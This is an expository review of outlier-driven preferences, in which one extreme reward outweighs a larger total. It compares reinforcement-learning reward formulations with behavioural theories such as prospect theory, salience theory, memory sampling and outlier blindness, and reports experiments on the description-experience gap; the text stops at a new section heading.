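# Outlier-driven preferences: when one extreme reward outweighs a larger total

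## What counts as an outlier-driven preference

An outlier-driven preference is a preference for an option because of one or a few extreme rewards, even though another option gives more in total or on average. Economists look for such preferences in the demand for lottery tickets, and psychologists look for them in experiments on memory and repeated choice. Computer scientists have begun to find something similar in programs that learn from reward. Whether a choice counts as outlier-driven depends on how one adds up the rewards and why the chooser made it.

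*Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) compares two paths of ten steps each. The steady path gives 2 points at every step. The peak path gives 10 at step three, 6 at step ten and nothing at the other eight steps. The rewards are certain, so anyone who takes a path collects everything on it. In the paper, a small neural network learned to assign a higher value to the peak path than to the steady one. Which path is better depends on the rule for combining the rewards.

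| Rule | Steady path | Peak path | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all rewards | 20 | 16 | Steady |
| Average per step | 2 | 1.6 | Steady |
| Largest single reward | 2 | 10 | Peak |
| Mean of the largest and the last reward | 2 | 8 | Peak |

The last row is a simple version of the peak-end rule, which psychologists use to describe how people judge past experiences. Someone who leaves the steps with no reward out of the average gets 8 for the peak path and reverses the second row by mistake.

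A reward here is a number attached to a step or an outcome, and the total reward, or return, is the sum of those numbers. Often a later reward counts for less than an earlier one. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the discounted total of a ten-step path is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^9 r_{10}.$$

At the discount factor of 0.95 that Veselý and colleagues use, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peak path 12.81. The steady path stays ahead by at least 1.28 points at every constant discount factor from 0 to 1, so ordinary impatience cannot explain a preference for the peak path.

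When outcomes depend on chance, people usually compare options by expected value, the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 10% chance of 40 points has an expected value of 4 points. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, the program's task is to maximise its expected total reward. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that it uses to select actions or answers. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat plain totals, discounted totals and long-run averages as versions of this task.

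Nobody can write down the reward for a good chatbot answer, so developers collect human judgements of answers and use these to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the chatbot's policy to favour answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this score as at best a proxy for the real objective.

### Extreme, rare and salient

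An extreme outcome is the best or worst that a chooser meets in a given setting, or close to it. A rare outcome has a low probability, whatever its size. People confuse the two because jackpots and plane crashes are both rare and extreme, but experimenters can separate them. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, set the threshold for "rare" at a 20% chance and built two sets of payoffs around it. In one set, a risky option paid 40 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, and a matching option lost 40 with the same odds. The zero was rare but not extreme, because it lay in the middle of the range from −40 to +40. The other set reversed the probabilities, so the wins and losses of 40 were both rare and extreme.

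An outcome can also be extreme and common. In the experiments of *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, each risky option had two equally likely outcomes, so an outcome could be the best on offer and still occur half the time. The 10 on the peak path is a peak, meaning the largest single reward (or most intense moment) in a sequence, and it occurs every time.

Whether an outcome is extreme depends on the other outcomes in the same setting. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 30 and the alternative is a sure 20. The 10 is the low extreme if the other options in the setting pay more, and the 30 is the high extreme if they pay less. According to *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, people avoid the same gamble more in the first case than in the second.

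Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Salience*, call a stimulus salient when it draws attention automatically because it contrasts with its surroundings, is surprising or is prominent. Their examples include the price of bottled water on a first visit to an airport. That price is surprising, even though every bottle in the shop may cost the same and many other things there cost more. On the steady path, a light that flashes when the fourth 2 arrives would make that reward salient, though it would still be as large and as certain as the other nine.

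The distinctions matter because the effects can run in opposite directions. Mason and colleagues start from two established findings. People who learn payoffs by experience tend to choose as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are, and as if extreme outcomes were more likely than they are. A rare jackpot is both rare and extreme, so a study that varies only its probability or only its size will miss one of the two effects.

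### A different goal, a distorted weight or a wrong estimate

Someone who takes the peak path and collects 16 points instead of 20 may never have wanted the largest total. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drug discovery, where a program builds one candidate molecule after another and only the best one is useful. If the ten steps were ten molecules, the peak path would be the right choice, because its best molecule would score 10 and the other path's best would score 2. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, pursue a similar goal when they train a language model on a single open problem. The model makes 25,600 attempts in a run, and the method returns only the highest-scoring one. They write that a policy may have a very low expected reward as long as it beats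 the best known solution once.

A goal of this sort can justify picking an option with a lower average reward. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies programs that get $K$ attempts at a task and keep the best result. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of ½ almost every time, and a risky action gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. For a single attempt, the safe action is about twice as good on average. With two attempts, the best result averages about ½ if both are safe and about ⅝ if one is safe and one is risky. With three attempts, even taking the risky action every time (about 0.58) is better than taking the safe action every time.

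"Only the best counts" is too loose a description, though, to settle which path is right, because the maximum can be taken over whole attempts or over single rewards. Poiani and colleagues add up the rewards in each attempt and then take the best attempt. Under that rule the steady path still scores higher, 20 to 16, however many attempts there are. Gottipati and colleagues instead take the largest reward within a single path.

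The goal may also involve a utility curve, which converts points into their value to the chooser. If each reward is worth its square, the steady path is worth 40 and the peak path 136, so a chooser with this curve makes no mistake in preferring the peak path. Most economists instead assume that each further point is worth a little less than the one before, which favors the steady path even more than the point totals do.

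Bowling and colleagues work out which goals a program can pursue by maximising a sum of rewards that each depend only on its latest step. One of their conditions requires, roughly, that adding a given first step shrinks the gap between any two futures by the same factor. The goal of getting the largest single reward does not meet this condition. After an immediate reward of 5, futures whose best rewards are 2 and 4 become equally good, while futures whose best rewards are 8 and 10 stay as far apart as before. The goal can still be expressed as a sum if the program remembers the best reward so far and counts only improvements on it as reward. The peak path then totals 10 and the steady path totals 2. Whether a choice gives "less in total" therefore depends on what counts as reward, and a critic has to specify that before calling the choice an error.

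With a distorted weight, the chooser does want the largest total and knows that the 10 is a 10, but lets it count for more than its share. Bordalo and colleagues write the value of an option as

$$V = \sum_k \pi_k a_k,$$

where each $a_k$ is an attribute or a payoff and $\pi_k$ is the weight it ought to have. In their account a salient $a_k$ gets a weight larger than $\pi_k$. On the peak path it takes a weight of 1.4 on the 10, with everything else counted correctly, to bring the path level with the steady one.

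A wrong estimate means the chooser has the right goal and weights but the wrong facts. Believing that step three yields 14, or that the steady path yields 1.6 a step, would make the paths look equal. Veselý and colleagues' network is an example, since they trained it to estimate a discounted total and it got the total wrong. A faulty reward model causes the same kind of error indirectly, because a policy that maximises the score perfectly will pick the wrong answer if the reward model overrates it.

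### Telling the three apart

A single choice is not enough to tell why someone prefers the peak path. The chooser might value a 10 at 14, give it 1.4 times its proper weight, or mistake it for a 14. Each of these produces the same tie at 20, and anything beyond that tips the choice to the peak path.

More data alone would not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", the procedure, rational or not, that turns rewards into actions. They prove that any reward function can produce any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. Preferring simple explanations does not settle which reward function is correct, because every sensible account of a person has an alternative of similar complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite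 and plans in exactly the wrong way.

Researchers therefore have to make their own assumptions, which can be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume the chooser is rational apart from random noise. If someone systematically overweights peaks, researchers using such a method may well conclude that the person prefers peaks.

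In practice the assumptions can be fairly modest, and some observations do separate the cases. The easiest is to write the payoffs down and offer the choice again. A chooser who had simply misjudged the peak path should now switch, and the others should not. Changing the payoffs helps with the rest. If the steady path paid 9 a step, its total would be 90. Someone who cares only about the largest single reward would still take the peak path, because 10 beats 9, and would leave it once the steady path paid 11. Someone who wants the total but gives the 10 one and a half times its weight would have left much earlier, as soon as the steady path paid more than 2.1. A change of setting is informative too. A fixed utility curve gives the same answer about the 10-or-30 gamble whatever other options are around, so if preferences shift with the company, the curve cannot be the whole explanation. (A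 distorted weight could be behind the shift, but so could a memory that misreports how often the extremes came up.)

Another approach is to ask people for their estimate and compare it with their choices. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had 24 students press one of two unmarked buttons a hundred times. One button always lost them 3 points. The other lost them 20 points with a probability of 15% and otherwise nothing. From round 51 on, the students also stated how likely the loss of 20 was on the next round. Their average answer was 27%, well above the 16% or so that they had seen. At 27%, the risky button's expected loss was 5.4 points a press, compared with 3 for the safe one, yet they pressed the risky button in 80% of those rounds. They overestimated the chance of the rare loss but still chose as if it hardly mattered,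 so a wrong estimate cannot explain why they preferred the risky button.

The remaining explanations are a distorted weight or a curved utility, which would make a loss of 20 hurt much less than its size suggests. Earlier results that Barron and Yechiam reprint are evidence against the curved utility. Given a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, people took the gamble 60% of the time. Given a sure loss of 9 or a 90% chance of losing 10, they took it only 37% of the time. A curve that makes people gamble to avoid a sure loss should have done so in both problems. Both results fit if people treat the less likely outcome as even less likely than it is. The case for distorted weights still rests on ruling out other explanations, as it usually does.

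### When the rare payoff should decide

Some choices depend on a single outlier but are not errors. One example is choosing a 1% chance of 10,000 over a sure 50. The gamble has an expected value of 100, twice the sure payment, so a chooser who wants the highest expected value should take it. This preference depends entirely on one extreme payoff, but the definition does not cover it because no other option gives more on average.

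The more likely mistake here is turning down the gamble. Anyone who treats the 1% chance as less than 0.5% will take the sure 50. So will many people who judge by experience, because there is about a 60% chance that fifty tries all yield zero. But refusing is not always a mistake. If the first 50 points matter far more to someone than the last 5,000, a curved utility function justifies taking the sure 50.

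Many experiments in this field avoid the question of whether a preference is an error by making the options equal in expected value. Barron and Yechiam's two buttons both lost 3 points a press on average. In the experiment by Mason and colleagues, the alternative to a 10% chance of 40 was a sure 4. This design is sensitive because the average payoff favors neither option, so even a slight pull from the extreme outcome can show up in people's choices. But a person who takes the gamble every time ends up, over a long run, with about as much as the sure payment would have given them.

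To show that the preference loses people points, the experimenter has to measure how strong it is, for instance by raising the sure reward until people accept it. Someone who won't give up the 10% chance of 40 points for less than a sure 6 is treating the chance as if it were 15% (assuming that points are worth their face value to them), and loses a point on average each time they turn down a sure 5. Mason and colleagues included some choices with clearly unequal values, such as a risky gain against a sure loss, and excluded the nine of their 250 participants who picked the better option less than 60% of the time. Those trials show that the remaining participants had learned roughly what each option yielded, but the gaps in value were too wide to reveal how much anyone would give up for a chance at the extreme outcome.

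## Theories of why extreme outcomes get extra weight

Suppose someone can choose between 36 points for certain and a 10% chance of 270 points, with nothing otherwise. The gamble yields 27 points on average, 9 fewer than the certain option. Six theories apply to this choice, but only one, with the parameters its authors fitted, clearly predicts that people take the gamble.

### When people know the odds

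Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out the best known of the six, cumulative prospect theory. In their account a person turns each payoff into a subjective value and each probability into a decision weight, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. For gains, the formulas are

$$v(x) = x^{0.88}, \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}.$$

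The two exponents are medians for 25 graduate students. The first makes each additional point worth slightly less than the one before. The second overweights probabilities below roughly a third and underweights those above it.

A 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186, and 270 points have a value of 137.9, so a 10% chance of 270 points scores about 25.7. This is higher than the 23.4 for a sure 36 points, so the gamble is preferred. The value curve alone would make the gamble worth no more than a sure 20 points, but nearly doubling the weight on the 10% chance raises that to a sure 40.

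The word "cumulative" refers to how the theory treats gambles with many outcomes. The weight of a gain is $w$ applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w$ applied to the chance of doing strictly better. With ten equally likely prizes, the best gets a weight of 0.186, the worst gets 0.288, and one in the middle gets about 0.05. Extreme outcomes get extra weight because they are at the ends of the ranking, regardless of how far they are from the other outcomes. If the top prize rose from 270 to 2,700, its weight would still be 0.186. Losses have their own, similar weighting curve, which is how the theory explains why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

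Because the weight doesn't depend on the size of the prize and the value curve is a power function, a 10% chance of any prize should be worth about 15% of that prize. The students' answers agree with this only roughly. Tversky and Kahneman had them choose between each gamble and a series of sure amounts, and took the point where they switched as the gamble's worth. A 10% chance of 50 dollars was worth 9 dollars to the median student, or 18% of the prize. A 10% chance of 200 dollars was worth 20 dollars, or 10% of the prize, which is the gamble's expected value. This is the most similar gamble in the data, and someone who treated the 270 points the same way would value the gamble at 27 and take the sure 36. The theory predicts the opposite choice, based on a curve fitted to many gambles.

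The broader pattern is better supported, since 22 of the 25 students tended to take risks when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and to avoid them when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. But the two psychologists doubted that their formula was accurate in detail, and suspected that the weights also depend on the number, spacing and size of the outcomes.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, build that dependence in. Their chooser compares the options state by state, where a state is one combination of what each option pays. If one option pays $x$ and the other pays $y$, they measure the salience of the state with, for example,

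$$\sigma(x, y) = \frac{|x - y|}{|x| + |y| + \theta}.$$

The chooser ranks the states from most to least salient, multiplies the probability of the state ranked $k$ by $\delta^k$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and prefers the first option if

$$\sum_s \delta^{k_s}\, \pi_s\, (x_s - y_s) > 0.$$

With $\delta = 1$ this is ordinary expected value. The economists use $\delta = 0.7$ and $\theta = 0.1$ as reference values but do not present them as a formal calibration.

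In the worked choice, winning the gamble pays 270 compared with the sure 36, which gives a salience of 0.76. Losing pays 0 compared with 36, which gives a salience of almost 1. Salience depends on proportions, so a drop from 36 to 0 is more salient than a rise from 36 to 270. The 10% chance of winning therefore counts as only about 7%, which makes the gamble worth 19.5, well below the sure 36. Under this theory, an extreme payoff can lose weight if the opposite extreme is more salient.

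The answer changes if the person prices the gamble by itself. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people then compare it with having nothing. The two differ only if the gamble wins, so the 10% chance of winning now counts as 13.7% and the gamble is worth 37. The same person would therefore price the gamble at 37 and then turn it down for 36. Psychologists have found such reversals with other pairs of gambles, and neither expected utility theory (where people weight the value of each outcome by its true probability) nor prospect theory can explain them.

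In one experiment similar to the worked choice, the economists offered participants either a sure 20 dollars or a 5% chance of 400 dollars, and 80% preferred the sure amount. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory values that gamble at about 40 dollars, twice the sure amount. When the economists added 2,080 dollars to every payoff, 65% took the gamble. Salience theory accounts for the switch because a drop from 2,100 to 2,080 is barely noticeable. A more sharply curved value function could reconcile prospect theory with the first result, and researchers fitting other data have found exponents of 0.5 and 0.37. But the curve would then have to change from one set of choices to the next, and the theory would lose much of its predictive power.

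A sharper test uses a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If a 66% chance of 2,400 is replaced with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, the choice is between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and most people switch to the larger prize. Under expected utility theory they should not switch, because both options changed in the same way. Prospect theory explains the switch by the special weight people give to certainty. Salience theory explains it by a change in which outcome stands out. In the first choice it is the zero, but in the second both options can pay zero, so the 2,500 stands out instead.

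The two explanations make different predictions when the experimenter links the options so that both pay the common amount in the same 66% of cases. Each option still has the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so prospect theory's weights don't change and it predicts that people will keep switching. Salience theory predicts that they will stop, because a state where both options pay the same has no salience and is ignored. Bordalo and colleagues ran this version, and about 80% of people made the same choice both times. That counts against prospect theory's formula, but not necessarily against the whole theory, which has always allowed for people simplifying a problem by deleting what the options share, though it has no formal rule for when they do so.

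Salience theory also has weaknesses. When $\delta$ is 0.7, a state that ranks one place below another in salience loses 30% of its relative weight, even if the two are almost equally salient. The economists acknowledge this and suggest a smooth version. The predictions also depend on which alternatives the person has in mind. Evidence that a payoff keeps the same weight whatever the alternatives would refute the theory.

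### When people rely on a few memories

Someone who has learned the payoffs by experience may rely on only a few memories of past outcomes, rather than distorting a stated probability such as 10%. In *MEM-EX*, Hotaling, Donkin and colleagues (2020) model a chooser who draws a handful of remembered outcomes for each option, averages them and compares the averages. The draws are with replacement, so one memory can come up twice. The model also allows for a general leaning towards safe or risky options, which the calculations below leave out.

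With three draws, the chance that the prize never comes up is $0.9^3$, or 73%. People who don't recall the prize value the gamble at zero and take the sure 36. The other 27% recall it at least once, conclude that it turns up at least a third of the time, and value the gamble at 90 or more. The average estimate is still 27, which is correct, but most people underweight the prize and the rest heavily overweight it.

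The model therefore predicts that people who recall three draws will make the same choices whether the sure payment is 1 point or 89, because the remembered average is either 0 or at least 90. Recalling more draws also does not steadily improve choices. With seven draws, a single prize still gives an average above 36, and 52% of people take the gamble. With eight, a single prize is no longer enough, and the figure drops to 19%. People presumably differ in how many draws they recall, which would blur these jumps. But if choices tracked the sure payment closely even among people who recalled very few draws, that would be evidence against the model.

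People who try a gamble only a few times may, by bad luck, never see its prize, which would have a similar effect. Hotaling and colleagues rule this out by showing every participant outcomes in proportions that match the true odds, so any failure to consider the prize must come from memory.

Their model also has a term for outcomes that come to mind too easily. An ordinary memory has a weight of 1, and a salient one has a weight of up to 2. If $b$ is the weight of the prize, each draw produces it with probability

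$$q = \frac{bp}{bp + 1 - p}.$$

At the maximum of $b = 2$, a prize with a 10% chance makes up 18% of what people recall. The average estimate of the gamble rises from 27 to 49, well above the sure 36. But the prize is missing from three draws 55% of the time, so most people still refuse. Half would accept at a boost of about 2.3. This is one way extreme outcomes can gain weight while rare ones remain underweighted.

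The boost has a larger effect when the extreme outcome is common. Suppose people choose between a sure 20 and an even chance of 40 or nothing. With three draws and no boost, half would take the gamble. If the 40 comes to mind twice as easily as the zero, 74% would. But Hotaling and colleagues tested the boost by highlighting outcomes on the screen, so their results do not show that a large payoff gets the boost merely for being large.

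Confusing one payoff with another can also make people seem drawn to the prize. In the same model, people sometimes store the wrong payoff. Most outcomes are zeros, so most of these mistakes turn a zero into a prize. If people mix up the 270 and the zero 10% of the time, the prize makes up 18% of their memories, the same share as when the prize is twice as easy to recall.

### Why a mind might oversample extremes

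In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that boosting the recall of extremes is a sensible way to use limited time, though it may look like a defect. Their model, utility-weighted sampling, addresses which outcomes a person should imagine when they decide by imagining only a few.

Let $\Delta u$ be how much better off the person would be with one option than with the other, and let $\mu$ be its true average. If the imagined outcomes come from some distribution $q$ instead of the true distribution $p$, the person can correct for this by giving each outcome a weight of $p/q$. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With $s$ samples, the variance of the resulting estimate is roughly

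$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_o \frac{p(o)^2\,(\Delta u(o) - \mu)^2}{q(o)}.$$

The best $q$ makes this sum as small as possible while still adding up to 1. Raising $q(o)$ slightly shrinks that outcome's term at a rate of $p(o)^2(\Delta u(o)-\mu)^2/q(o)^2$. At the optimum this rate must be equal for all outcomes, because otherwise it would pay to shift some samples from one outcome to another. It follows that

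$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|\Delta u(o) - \mu|.$$

So the person should imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability times its distance from the average, $\mu$. They don't know $\mu$, since that is what they are trying to find out, so Lieder and colleagues replace it with the average of past outcomes or, for a choice between two described options, with zero.

One example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, in which surviving is worth +1 and dying is worth minus a billion. Someone who imagines outcomes at their true frequencies must imagine 51 of them to have a 99.99% chance of thinking of death at least once. Under the weighted rule, the first outcome imagined is almost certain to be death. The resulting estimate overstates the expected harm about sixfold, but the person quickly makes the right decision.

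In the worked choice, winning is 234 points better than the sure 36, and losing is 36 points worse. Multiplying these differences by their probabilities gives 23.4 and 32.4, so winning makes up 42% of the imagined outcomes instead of 10%. The correction then weights each sample in inverse proportion to the size of its difference. This cancels the size and leaves only the sign, so the person can just count which option came out ahead more often.

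With three samples, the weighted sampler takes the gamble 38% of the time, compared with 27% for someone who makes three plain draws. The weighted sampler does worse here because the sure 36 is the better option. If the sure payment were 18, the gamble would be better, and the weighted sampler would take it 66% of the time, while the plain sampler would still take it only 27% of the time. Over the two problems, the weighted sampler chooses correctly about 64% of the time and the plain sampler exactly half the time.

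Weighting the samples biases the estimate. With three weighted samples, the gamble appears on average to be about 12 points better than the sure 36, when it is actually 9 points worse. The typical error is also larger, about 70 points against 47 for plain sampling. The derivation is least reliable for the very short samples that motivate it, because its variance formula is an approximation that improves as the number of samples grows. In the long run, the weighted rule cuts the variance of this estimate to about 37% of what plain sampling gives, but with three samples it does not reduce the variance. The rule can still lead to better choices, as it does here.

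If the person perceives the payoffs accurately, counting the samples favours whichever option has the higher expected value, and when the two are equal it favours neither. To explain why people prefer a long shot to receiving its expected value for certain, Lieder and colleagues also have to assume random noise in how people perceive payoffs. The noise often makes a small disadvantage look like an advantage but rarely reverses a large difference, so it favours a gamble with a rare big win and frequent small losses.

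Unlike prospect theory, this theory says that oversampling depends on the size of an outcome, whatever its probability. When two gains are equally likely, prospect theory always gives the better one a weight of 0.42 and the worse one 0.58. It therefore cannot overweight the best outcome in one setting and the worst in another, as people who learn from experience seem to do.

Lieder and colleagues also tested their idea outside gambling by asking people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people overestimated its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46). They overestimated murder more than a hundredfold and slightly underestimated headaches. But most of the extreme events were also rare, and people tend to overestimate small numbers whether or not the event is extreme. Better evidence comes from experiments in which extreme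 and moderate outcomes are equally frequent and people still recall the extreme ones more readily. If this difference in recall disappeared under careful controls, the theory would lose its main support.

### When the offer is better than expected

Cells that release the brain chemical dopamine respond when things turn out better or worse than expected, a difference that researchers call a reward prediction error. Dopamine also affects how willing people are to take risks. In *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) propose that these two effects interfere with each other, so that a pleasant surprise just before a choice makes people more willing to take risks.

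In their model a person learns two numbers about each option. One is its average reward, $Q$. The other is its spread, $S$, the typical distance of a reward from that average. After each reward $r$, both move a little towards the latest evidence:

$$\Delta Q = \alpha_Q (r - Q), \qquad \Delta S = \alpha_S (|r - Q| - S).$$

Two pathways in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, carry this information. One promotes an action and mainly reflects its better outcomes, while the other holds the action back and reflects its worse ones. Dopamine shifts the balance between them. The pull of an option then comes to

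$$A = Q + \tanh(\omega\delta)\, S,$$

where $\delta$ is the surprise at the moment the options appear: the average value of the options on offer, minus the average value of everything that might have been on offer. The constant $\omega$ sets how strongly surprise matters, and the function tanh keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1. The option with the stronger pull is more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be.

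The worked gamble has a $Q$ of 27 and an $S$ of 48.6, and the sure payment has a $Q$ of 36 and an $S$ of 0. The gamble has the stronger pull only if the multiplier is above 0.185. So the same person should lean towards the gamble in a poor environment, where any offer of this quality is better than usual, and towards the sure 36 in a rich one.

The researchers tested this with pictures that paid 60 or 40 points on average, with either a wide or a narrow spread. Being offered two 60-point pictures is a pleasant surprise, while being offered two 40-point pictures is a disappointment. As predicted, people took more risks when both pictures averaged 60 than when both averaged 40. The experiment supports the link between surprise and risk-taking, but it leaves open whether dopamine is the cause, because the researchers didn't measure it.

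The account is limited as an explanation of outlier-driven preferences because it contains nothing specific to extremes. For example, suppose one option pays 45 nine times out of ten and otherwise 95, while another pays 55 nine times out of ten and otherwise 5. Both average 50 and have a spread of 9, so the model gives them equal pull at every level of surprise. If people consistently preferred the option with the rare jackpot, or avoided the one with the rare disaster, the model could not explain it.

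### When outliers look smaller than they are

Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford (2021), in *Outlier Blindness*, argue that people perceive rare, extreme values as less extreme than they are, whereas in the theories so far the extreme payoff keeps its true size. Their argument starts from efficient coding, the idea from neuroscience that the brain devotes its limited precision to the values it encounters most often.

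In their model, seeing an amount $x$ produces a noisy internal signal with average $m(x)$. The signal can vary only within fixed limits. Where $m$ is steep, two nearby amounts produce clearly different signals, and where it is flat, people confuse them. Since the total rise of $m$ is limited, making it steeper in one place means making it flatter in another. The best slope turns out to be

$$m'(x) \propto f(x)^{\alpha},$$

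where $f(x)$ is how often amounts near $x$ occur. The exponent is 1 if the goal is to say correctly which of two amounts is larger, ⅔ if it is to end up with as much as possible, and ⅓ if it is to keep the squared error of the estimates small. Suppose amounts near 270 are a hundred times rarer than amounts near 36. The slope there is then a hundredth, about a twentieth or about a fifth as steep, depending on the goal.

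Poor discrimination leads to underestimation when the brain makes its best guess at the amount behind the signal. If the signal is uninformative, that guess shifts towards what is normal, so a very large amount looks smaller than it is and a very large loss looks less bad. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford also address the objection that evolution should have kept people alert to disasters, which matter more than their frequency suggests. Precision in the tail improves if losses hurt increasingly steeply as they grow. But when amounts follow a bell curve and the pain grows as a power of the loss, the slope still falls to zero far enough out.

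They tested the first step without using money, because choices about money mix perception with attitudes to risk. They had 63 students judge which of two grey rectangles was darker. After 40 trials with shades from one range, the students saw a pair from well outside that range. The students judged such pairs correctly 61% of the time, compared with 79% for the same pairs when they were used to similar shades. The difference disappeared when the students had seen a range for only three trials, too few to form expectations.

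This is good evidence that expectations affect how well people tell values apart, but it does not directly show that people underestimate outliers. Extending the result from shades of grey to sums of money also relies on an analogy, which has some support in neuroscience. The theory would be wrong about money if people judged unexpected amounts as accurately as familiar ones.

On this account, someone who has learned the odds by experience should undervalue the gamble in the worked example, because the 270 looks smaller than it is. They would prefer the sure 36 by a wider margin than the expected values justify. When the odds are stated, the brain also has to encode the number "10%", and an unusually small probability drifts towards the middle too. If 10% looks like 15% and 270 looks like 240, the gamble seems to be worth exactly 36. The theory can therefore accommodate overweighting of rare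 prizes when people read the odds and underweighting when they learn them by experience. But it makes no firm prediction for described gambles unless we know whether the prize or the probability is distorted more.

Outlier blindness and utility-weighted sampling both assume a brain with limited resources, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions because they concern different tasks. Lieder and colleagues ask which outcomes are worth considering, and a rare event is worth considering if it is large enough. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford ask how precisely to record the amounts, which depends mostly on how often they occur. Both theories could be true of the same person. If a jackpot of 270 comes to mind twice as easily as it should but looks like 198, the gamble seems worth 36 on average, the same as the sure payment. An experimenter who looked only at choices might then conclude that neither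 bias was strong.

### The same gamble under each theory

Lowering the sure payment from 36 to 18 makes the gamble the better option and reveals differences that a single choice would not show. Each percentage in the table is the share of choices that go to the named option.

| Rule or theory | Against a sure 36 | Against a sure 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Sure | Gamble |
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | Gamble | Gamble |
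| Salience theory, reference values | Sure | Gamble |
| Three remembered draws | Sure (73%) | Sure (73%) |
| Three draws, prize recalled twice as easily | Sure (55%) | Sure (55%) |
| Utility-weighted sampling, three samples, no noise | Sure (62%) | Gamble (66%) |
| Prediction errors | Gamble favoured only after a good enough surprise | Gamble favoured unless the offer disappoints enough |
| Outlier blindness, odds learned by experience | Sure | Gamble, if the 270 looks like more than 180 |

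Prospect theory and the three-draw model make opposite predictions, and a person who chose as either one predicts would fail to maximise points on one of the two choices. The theories need not conflict, though, because prospect theory's parameters come from gambles with stated odds, while the three-draw model is about remembered gambles. A fair comparison has to test both on the same kind of gamble.

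Salience theory makes the same predictions as expected value for both choices, so neither choice can distinguish the two theories. Adding 1,000 points to every payoff separates them. The choice is then between a sure 1,036 and a gamble that pays 1,270 one time in ten and 1,000 otherwise. The gamble still pays 9 points less on average, and the differences that the sampling models use don't change. Prospect theory favours the gamble in both versions. Salience theory favours the sure payment in the original version, but once the zero is gone, the 1,270 becomes the most striking payoff and the theory narrowly favours the gamble.

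## Experiments in which people and pigeons learn payoffs by choosing

People often make different choices about the same gamble depending on whether they are told its odds or learn what it pays by trying it. A rare jackpot attracts many people who read about it but far fewer who learn about it from experience. The best and worst payoffs in an experiment also sway choices even when they are not rare, though mainly among people who learn by experience.

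### Reading the odds or sampling them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unmarked buttons and could press each one as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making a single choice for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems below. Each option pays either the amount shown or nothing.

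| Option with the higher average | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading | Chose the better option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | Sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | Sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

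The students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome hardly counted. In the first row, the rare outcome is getting nothing, so ignoring it makes the gamble look like an almost certain 4. The rare outcome in the fifth row is the 32, and without it the gamble looks worthless. The readers tended to choose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, as prospect theory predicts. Psychologists call this difference between samplers and readers the description-experience gap.

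Neither group chose especially well. On average across the six problems, the readers picked the better option 51% of the time and the samplers 41%. Ignoring rare outcomes helps people when those outcomes would have put them off the better option, as in the first row, but it hurts them when an option is better only because of its rare outcome.

The 10% chance of 32 points was worth 3.2 points on average, so the 80% of samplers who chose a sure 3 instead gave up money. At 2 cents a point, they lost only 0.4 cents on average. The experiment shows that people can lose money by neglecting a jackpot, but not how large a difference they would overlook.

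The typical sampler tried the jackpot button seven times, and 18 of the 25 who faced the problem never got the 32. Given what those 18 had seen, the sure 3 was the sensible choice. Across all the problems, people chose the option with a rare good outcome 23% of the time when that outcome had come up less often than expected from its probability, and 58% of the time otherwise.

The gap could therefore be due only to bad luck in sampling. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this objection to Fox and Hadar and argue that sampling error does not fully explain the gap. Barron and Yechiam's button experiment supports their argument, since the students overestimated the chance of a rare loss and still chose as if it hardly mattered. People also neglect rare outcomes in later experiments that show them every outcome, including those of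 the option they rejected.

### Choosing between doors

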